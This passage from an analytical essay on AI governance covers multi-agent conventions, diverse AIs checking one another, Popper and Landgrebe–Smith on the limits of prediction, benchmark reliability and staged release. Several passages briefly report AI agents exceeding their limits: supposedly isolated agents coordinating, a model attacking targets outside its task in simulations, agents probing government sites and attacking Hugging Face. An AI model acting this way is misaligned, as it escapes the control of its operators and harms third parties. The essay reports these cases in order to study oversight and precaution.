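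Ashery and colleagues conclude that such a collective bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents. In their analysis, the difference between M and Q was already present in a single agent, but it appeared only when the agent had a history to respond to. A test of isolated agents would therefore need to cover the possible histories. With two names, each interaction has four possible results, so five interactions give 4⁵ = 1,024 histories, which a researcher could test one by one. With ten names, each interaction has 100 possible results, so five interactions give 100⁵, or ten billion, histories. Running the whole group many times, as Ashery and colleagues did, is then much easier.

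They also tested whether a few stubborn agents could overturn a convention by always using the other name. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which name the group already used. In one case, a group abandoned the weaker name without any stubborn agents. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25 per cent, so neither people nor one language model would have been a good stand-in for another model here.

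Choosing between two letters is a very simple social problem, and every group contained copies of only one model. Ashery and colleagues also used models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old. More recent evidence that groups matter comes from outside such games. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had acted together. A test with one agent cannot show such coordination, so developers planning to release many agents also need to test them in groups.

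### Would diverse AIs be safer?

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), a preprint by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, argues from the limits on prediction that developers should stop aiming for a single, perfectly controlled AI. It proposes "agentic neurodivergence", meaning competing AIs whose goals overlap only partly or not at all. Co-author Hector Zenil also worked on the theorem that links endless evolution to undecidability.

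Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that any consistent formal system able to express enough arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. They reason that a generally intelligent AI will encounter such statements and have to rely on rules of thumb or outside information, which makes its behaviour unpredictable. A system restricted to much weaker arithmetic would be predictable, but not generally intelligent. They also reduce the problem of predicting an agent to Turing's halting problem. They infer that perfect alignment is impossible, and that a varied population of AIs that restrain each other would be safer than a uniform one.

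Turing proved that no method can predict the behaviour of every program, but developers can choose to build one whose important properties they can prove. A program with a timer that always stops it after ten minutes will halt, however complicated its calculations are. Similarly, an agent that has no means of sending money cannot send any, whatever it decides. A program can also behave predictably when given an unprovable statement, for example by reporting "unknown" if it has not found a proof in time. Such limits can guarantee that an agent will not do certain things, though not that it shares human values.

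The argument that AIs should be diverse because perfect control is impossible is even weaker. A group of interacting AIs is also a computational system, so if the theorem rules out perfect control of one AI, it also rules out perfect control of the group. The case for diversity needs a different reason, such as the hope that different systems will make different mistakes.

That hope is reasonable in some arrangements. Suppose three AIs check each proposed action, and each misses 10 per cent of harmful ones. All three miss only 0.1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but still miss 10 per cent if they are copies that always fail together. But diversity increases the risk if any one AI can do serious harm alone. Ten independent systems that each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster have a nearly 10 per cent chance of causing at least one, whereas for ten copies that always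 behave alike the chance is 1 per cent. Steinhardt also recommended using diverse systems to check one another, but warned that their different goals might produce worse goals for the group.

The experiments do not settle the matter. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues staged ten ethical debates among language models, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible*. In one setup, a human tried to unsettle ChatGPT and Llama, and the models mostly kept to stable, positive views. In the other, the team told small open models to argue against the consensus, and the group produced more than 12 clusters of opinion. The researchers interpret the greater variety as a sign of safety because no single opinion took over.

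However, variety of opinion does not measure harm. A group could disagree about euthanasia and still agree to help with a crime, or one member could help without asking the rest. The two arrangements also differed in their models, safeguards and source of contrary arguments, so it is unclear what caused the difference in results. The division between closed and open models is also doubtful, because Meta lets people download Llama's parameters.

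King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* compares the proposed population of diverse AIs to a natural ecosystem. That comparison is weak because the variety of cichlids in Lake Victoria did not control the Nile perch. To test whether diverse AIs do better, researchers would have to give uniform and mixed groups the same opportunities to cause harm, under the same safeguards, and compare how often each group took them.

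## Forecasting the course of AI and acting on uncertain forecasts

Developers can test existing AI systems, but governments and companies also have to plan for systems that nobody has built, which will depend partly on discoveries that nobody has made. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that logic limits such forecasts.

### Popper on future knowledge

Popper's target was "historicism", his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found the laws by which history must unfold. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument, which begins with these steps:

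1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper's reason for the second step is that anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. Malthus, for example, predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a computer, can predict its own future results.

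Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, an opinion piece from an institute that promotes free-market economics, objects that the second step is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it now, but this does not prove that there will be any new knowledge. The objection is logically correct but makes little difference to a forecaster, because past discoveries give good reason to expect more, as the article accepts.

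Popper's argument still allows many kinds of prediction. He accepted conditional predictions, such as what a tax cut will do under stated conditions. People can also predict that a discovery will come without knowing how it will work, as some did with television at the beginning of the twentieth century. They can predict rates of progress for the same reason. A drug regulator may have a good idea of how many new medicines will arrive next year without knowing any of their formulas. The argument also doesn't apply to knowledge that somebody already has. Much of AI's progress consists of machines learning to do what people can do, and predicting that a program will pass a law exam doesn't require legal knowledge that nobody has yet.

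*The problem of future knowledge* (Rescher, 2012) describes how forecasters must choose between detail and security. Someone who is fairly sure that a tree is about 25 feet tall can be almost certain that it is between 15 and 35. Similarly, "the best AI models will score higher next year" is a safer forecast than one that names the score, the model and the month. The most important discoveries are often the hardest to foresee. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Robert Millikan, for example, thought it highly improbable that atoms held any appreciable energy that people could tap.

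Popper also distinguished laws from trends. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". A trend only records what happened under certain conditions, and it can stop or reverse when they change. According to Kolt and colleagues, the computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. That growth will last only while companies can obtain enough money, chips and electricity, and choose to continue. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*). Nobody could have predicted the date of that decision from a graph of past progress.

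### Can a proof rule out human-level AI?

If nobody can describe the discoveries that lie ahead, it should also be hard to show that none of them will lead to human-level AI. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, nevertheless argue that such AI is mathematically impossible. They defend the argument again in their October 2026 paper. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
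2. Such systems are non-ergodic and keep changing, so mathematical models of them can only be partial and approximate.
3. Computers can only carry out mathematical models.
4. To match human intelligence, a computer would have to carry out an adequate model of the system that produces it.
5. Therefore no computer can match human intelligence.

This argument differs from Wolfram's. A computer of unlimited speed would not help, because it would still need a model to run. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they hold that the mind is physical.

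Landgrebe and Smith made an earlier version of the argument about conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that human-level AI would have to reproduce how people behave in dialogue, and that no program can do this because no mathematical model can capture that behaviour. Language models now hold long conversations with people every day. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that this is only partial emulation, which they compared to a weather forecast in *Why machines do not understand* (2023). But the comparison also suggests that a partial model may be enough, since a weather model can forecast better than any person without reproducing every eddy.

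Their opponents often appeal to *universal approximation*. Take any continuous function *f*, a closed and bounded range of inputs *K*, and a margin of error *ε*. If a network's units respond by a suitable rule (continuous, but not a polynomial), some network *g* with a single hidden layer satisfies

|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < *ε* for every *x* in *K*

If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to actions, the universal approximation theorem implies that a large enough network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem does not show that training will find this network. They add that it covers only a bounded range of inputs and a fixed function, while real situations are open-ended and keep changing.

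They are right about training. Their point about change is weaker, because a fixed function can respond to new circumstances if its input includes them. A chess program, for example, applies the same rules to positions that have never occurred before.

Other opponents appeal to physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would presumably include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture. They also point out that the simulation would require the equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ particles and of the surroundings they interact with. This is a serious obstacle to copying a brain particle by particle, but AI companies are not trying to do that. Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation would produce only one of a brain's possible histories and could not forecast an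 open environment. That asks too much of a machine, since intelligent people also live through only one history and cannot forecast the world.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that nobody can match the human brain because nobody can model it. No one has a full theory of how a grandmaster's brain chooses moves, yet chess programs beat every grandmaster. Natural selection produced human brains without any theory. Training similarly changes a network's parameters to improve its results, and its developers don't need to know how a brain gets the same results.

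Landgrebe and Smith note that intoxication and brain disease impair thought, and infer that intelligence needs the whole system. But damage to a system shows only what that particular system depends on. A petrol car stops when its tank is empty, but an electric car runs without one. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) similarly concludes that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows at most a practical impossibility with current mathematics, and that a machine may not need a perfect model at all.

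Landgrebe and Smith have a reply, because they count a trained network as a huge implicit model. They hold that it can capture only the regularities in its training data, and that human life keeps departing from these. The question is then how well trained systems cope with new situations. A system may still cope when conditions differ from its training data (distribution shift), though this is not guaranteed. Landgrebe and Smith also say that human brains respond suitably to unprecedented events without preparation. If brains, which are physical systems, can do this, Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason why no trained system could.

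In 2024 Iris van Rooij and others claimed to have proved that producing human-level AI by learning from data is computationally intractable, but their proof has a similar gap. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) found that the proof allows any distribution of data that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of these distributions are very hard to learn, but the proof does not show that human behaviour is one of them.

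### Hidden and new problems

Landgrebe and Smith also reject the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to report progress. They cite OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that the answers were in their training data. It also found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve.

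Having seen the answers makes a model's score too high, and tests that reject correct solutions make it too low. The 138 problems were 27.6 per cent of the whole set, so at least 16 per cent of the set was faulty. The audit is a good reason to distrust the scores, but not to assume that they were all too high.

Landgrebe and Smith make a more general criticism based on Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests do not prove human-level AI impossible, but they expect that tests with hidden and constantly renewed problems would show machines failing on anything absent from their training data.

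Some tests from 2026 come close to this description. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games that people can solve. When it was released in March, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on non-public games with the foundation's standard software. With software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory, it scored 99.9 per cent. The lower score is the fairer comparison with other models, and the difference shows how much a score can depend on the test set-up. Developers could also practise on public games of the same type, so they already knew the format even if the games were new.

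Progress on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, was just as fast. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that Astra had solved all but one of the 43 problems in the current version and then solved the last, after which Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had earlier corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026), so the 2025 and 2026 results are not on exactly the same test. OpenAI funded the collection and has had access to many of the problems, although Epoch kept some back.

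Testing AI on unsolved problems avoids the difficulty of leaked answers. OpenAI (October 2026), in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The company chose what to release and warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. AI has done less well on research with no checkable answer. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

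The evidence strongly suggests that trained systems can succeed at some tasks absent from their training data. It does not settle whether they can work reliably for months in a changing organisation, where nobody can check each step and people respond to what the systems do.

### Steady totals and irregular details

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, whose top score has risen fairly steadily. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an Epoch analysis of data up to December 2025, gives a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year, which is close to both rates.

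The index rises steadily even though scores on individual tests do not. In simplified form, it assumes that a model with capability *C* scores

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a test of difficulty *D*, where *a* sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose *a* is 0.3 and the test's difficulty is 160. A model at 145 scores 1 per cent, one at 160 scores 50 per cent, and one at 175 scores 99 per cent. If capability rises by 15 points a year, the test goes from almost impossible to almost solved in two years. If its difficulty is 175, the same change comes a year later. To place a new test on the scale, forecasters need some models that neither fail nor pass all of it. For a dangerous ability that no model has shown yet, they have no such scores.

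METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave three doubling times for different periods, and later estimates by other organisations are mostly about four months. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the doubling times lead to very different forecasts, here in working weeks of 40 hours:

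| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's data since 2024) | 7 weeks | 118 weeks |
| 4 months (later estimates) | 3 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 131 days (METR's data since 2023) | 3 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 196 days (METR's data since 2019) | 1.5 weeks | 5 weeks |

The starting value matters much less. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent, but at the fastest rate that delays the forecast by only a month. A more serious problem is that METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models have reached that limit, so nobody can check from these data which row is right.

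Expert forecasts of particular AI achievements have often been wrong. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores for June 2022. The forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and it scored 50.3 per cent. Progress on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images was slower than they expected. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3 per cent on average and the specialists 8.6 per cent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025.

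Some experts have also predicted change too early. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. AI may pass a test sooner than experts expect but affect work later than they expect. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that the share of large firms expanding their use of AI agents had risen from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

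*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms leading professionals in almost all mainly non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in 2032, but by a different definition. In another 2026 report, the institute said that its median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. That is a reason to expect some achievements sooner than the median forecast, but nobody knows how much to correct forecasts of abilities that no benchmark measures.

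Harms are even harder to predict from a trend, because they depend on what a system tends to do, who can use it and what protections are in place. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) described a simulation in which Astra, with its safety filters switched off, attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. The Capabilities Index was rising at its usual rate during this period and gave no reason to expect a change of that size.

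### When to act, and on how much evidence

Kolt and colleagues conclude that policymakers will often have to act before they know what an AI system can do. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of their paper, presents three principles, on timing, structure and risk thresholds.

They argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as knowledge improves. For example, closing borders does most to stop a pandemic before the disease has spread, when people know least about it. Intervention also has to work at a large enough scale. Human supervisors cannot review every action of a widely used trading program, so regulators may need automated checks even though those checks have faults.

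They want rules structured to change as evidence arrives. They found that the main AI frameworks in the United States, China and the European Union could all be revised, but did not specify what information should lead to a change. They think this vagueness is useful in some ways, because detailed rules cannot anticipate everything. But it also allows rules to change for reasons unrelated to evidence. A new US president revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

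On thresholds, Kolt and colleagues recommend acting on incomplete evidence. A regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim results from "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This is a form of the *precautionary principle*, which supports action before there is conclusive evidence of a risk. Critics object that it sacrifices the benefits of new technology and fails a cost-benefit analysis. Kolt and colleagues reply that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the harm from early action usually only adds up.

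Their reply holds only if the danger is likely enough. Suppose that a fault, if it exists, has done £1 million of damage so far, and that the total doubles every month. Restrictions would stop further damage but cost £2 million a month. Over six months they cost £12 million and prevent £63 million of damage, so on average they are worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 19 per cent. Over ten months they cost £20 million and prevent about £1 billion, so a 2 per cent chance is enough. Real damage does not double forever, and the cost of precaution can also grow, for example if delaying one medical tool delays others that would build on it.

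A threshold also needs someone to enforce it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A more basic objection is that people can use "complexity" to justify any policy. Kolt and colleagues use it to support early intervention. Popper thought unforeseeable consequences were a reason for "piecemeal social engineering", changing one thing at a time and correcting mistakes. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use the limits of prediction to argue for many competing AIs. Landgrebe and Smith use complexity to argue that fears of superintelligent machines are groundless.

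In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) also objects to the use of "complexity" as a slogan. He wants it to set a stricter standard for policy, requiring regulators to predict how companies will adapt to a rule. For example, a company might divide a high-risk system into parts that each fall outside the high-risk category. This demand is useful, but a similar standard should apply to Paz's own claim that regulation often moves harm elsewhere instead of removing it. If any fall in reported harm could be read as a sign of hidden harm, no evidence would count against the claim. A regulator who suspects such a shift should say beforehand where the harm is likely to appear, and then measure it there.

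### Choosing a policy that survives several futures

*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and others developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, does not begin with a single best forecast. Analysts use models to ask how each policy would perform in many possible futures:

1. List the available policies, the uncertain conditions and the results that matter.
2. Simulate each policy under many combinations of conditions, often thousands.
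3. Find the conditions in which a promising policy fails.
4. Change the policy to deal with those failures, and test it again.

One way to compare the results is *minimax regret*, which means choosing the policy whose largest regret across the futures is smallest. A policy's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result any available policy would have achieved there.

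Suppose a company has finished a new AI agent. It may be harmless, it may have a fault that shows up among the first users, or it may have one that appears only when many people use it. The numbers below are invented and represent net benefit to society:

| Policy | Harmless | Early fault | Late fault | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 100 | −200 | −200 | 220 |
| Short trial, then release to everyone | 80 | 20 | −150 | 160 |
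| Many small steps, with monitoring | 70 | 20 | −20 | 30 |
| Hold back for more tests | 40 | 10 | 10 | 60 |

If the company considers only the first three columns of the table, which leave out the late fault, a short trial looks best, with a maximum regret of 20. When the late fault is included, the short trial is a bad choice, and holding the agent back has the smallest maximum regret of the three policies other than small steps. The analysts can use this result to design a better trial, and releasing the agent in many small steps reduces the maximum regret to 30.

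Minimax regret ignores how likely each future is, so it can be too cautious. If the two faults are equally likely, immediate release has the highest average benefit when the total chance of a fault is below 13 per cent. People with good evidence for a lower figure should use that figure. Minimax regret is more useful when people cannot agree on the probabilities. It also does not account for futures missing from the table.

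### Monitoring and reversible steps

Releasing a system in steps lets a company observe some of what it would otherwise have to forecast. As with small behaviour tests, after *n* uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If the next step involves ten times as many uses, it could bring up to about 30 failures, whether the company has observed a thousand uses or a million. If the next step involves only twice as many uses, it could bring up to about 6. A company should therefore choose the size of a step by how many failures people could tolerate before it can respond. If one failure would be a catastrophe, even doubling is too fast, and the company needs some other evidence of safety.

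The calculation assumes that new users behave like earlier ones and that failures are independent. The first assumption fails if criminals get access later, and the second fails if thousands of agents begin to interact, so monitoring also needs to cover new kinds of use and coordination between agents.

Each step of a gradual release helps only if the company can undo it. The company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose parameters people have downloaded, and switching off a model does not reverse an attack it has already helped to carry out. Gradual release also has drawbacks, since people outside the first group have to wait for the benefits, and the company or regulator decides who gets access first.

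In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the company then cancelled the planned public release of the next version, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being evaluated at the time, so precautions have to start inside the company, with limits on what the agents can reach and a way to stop them.
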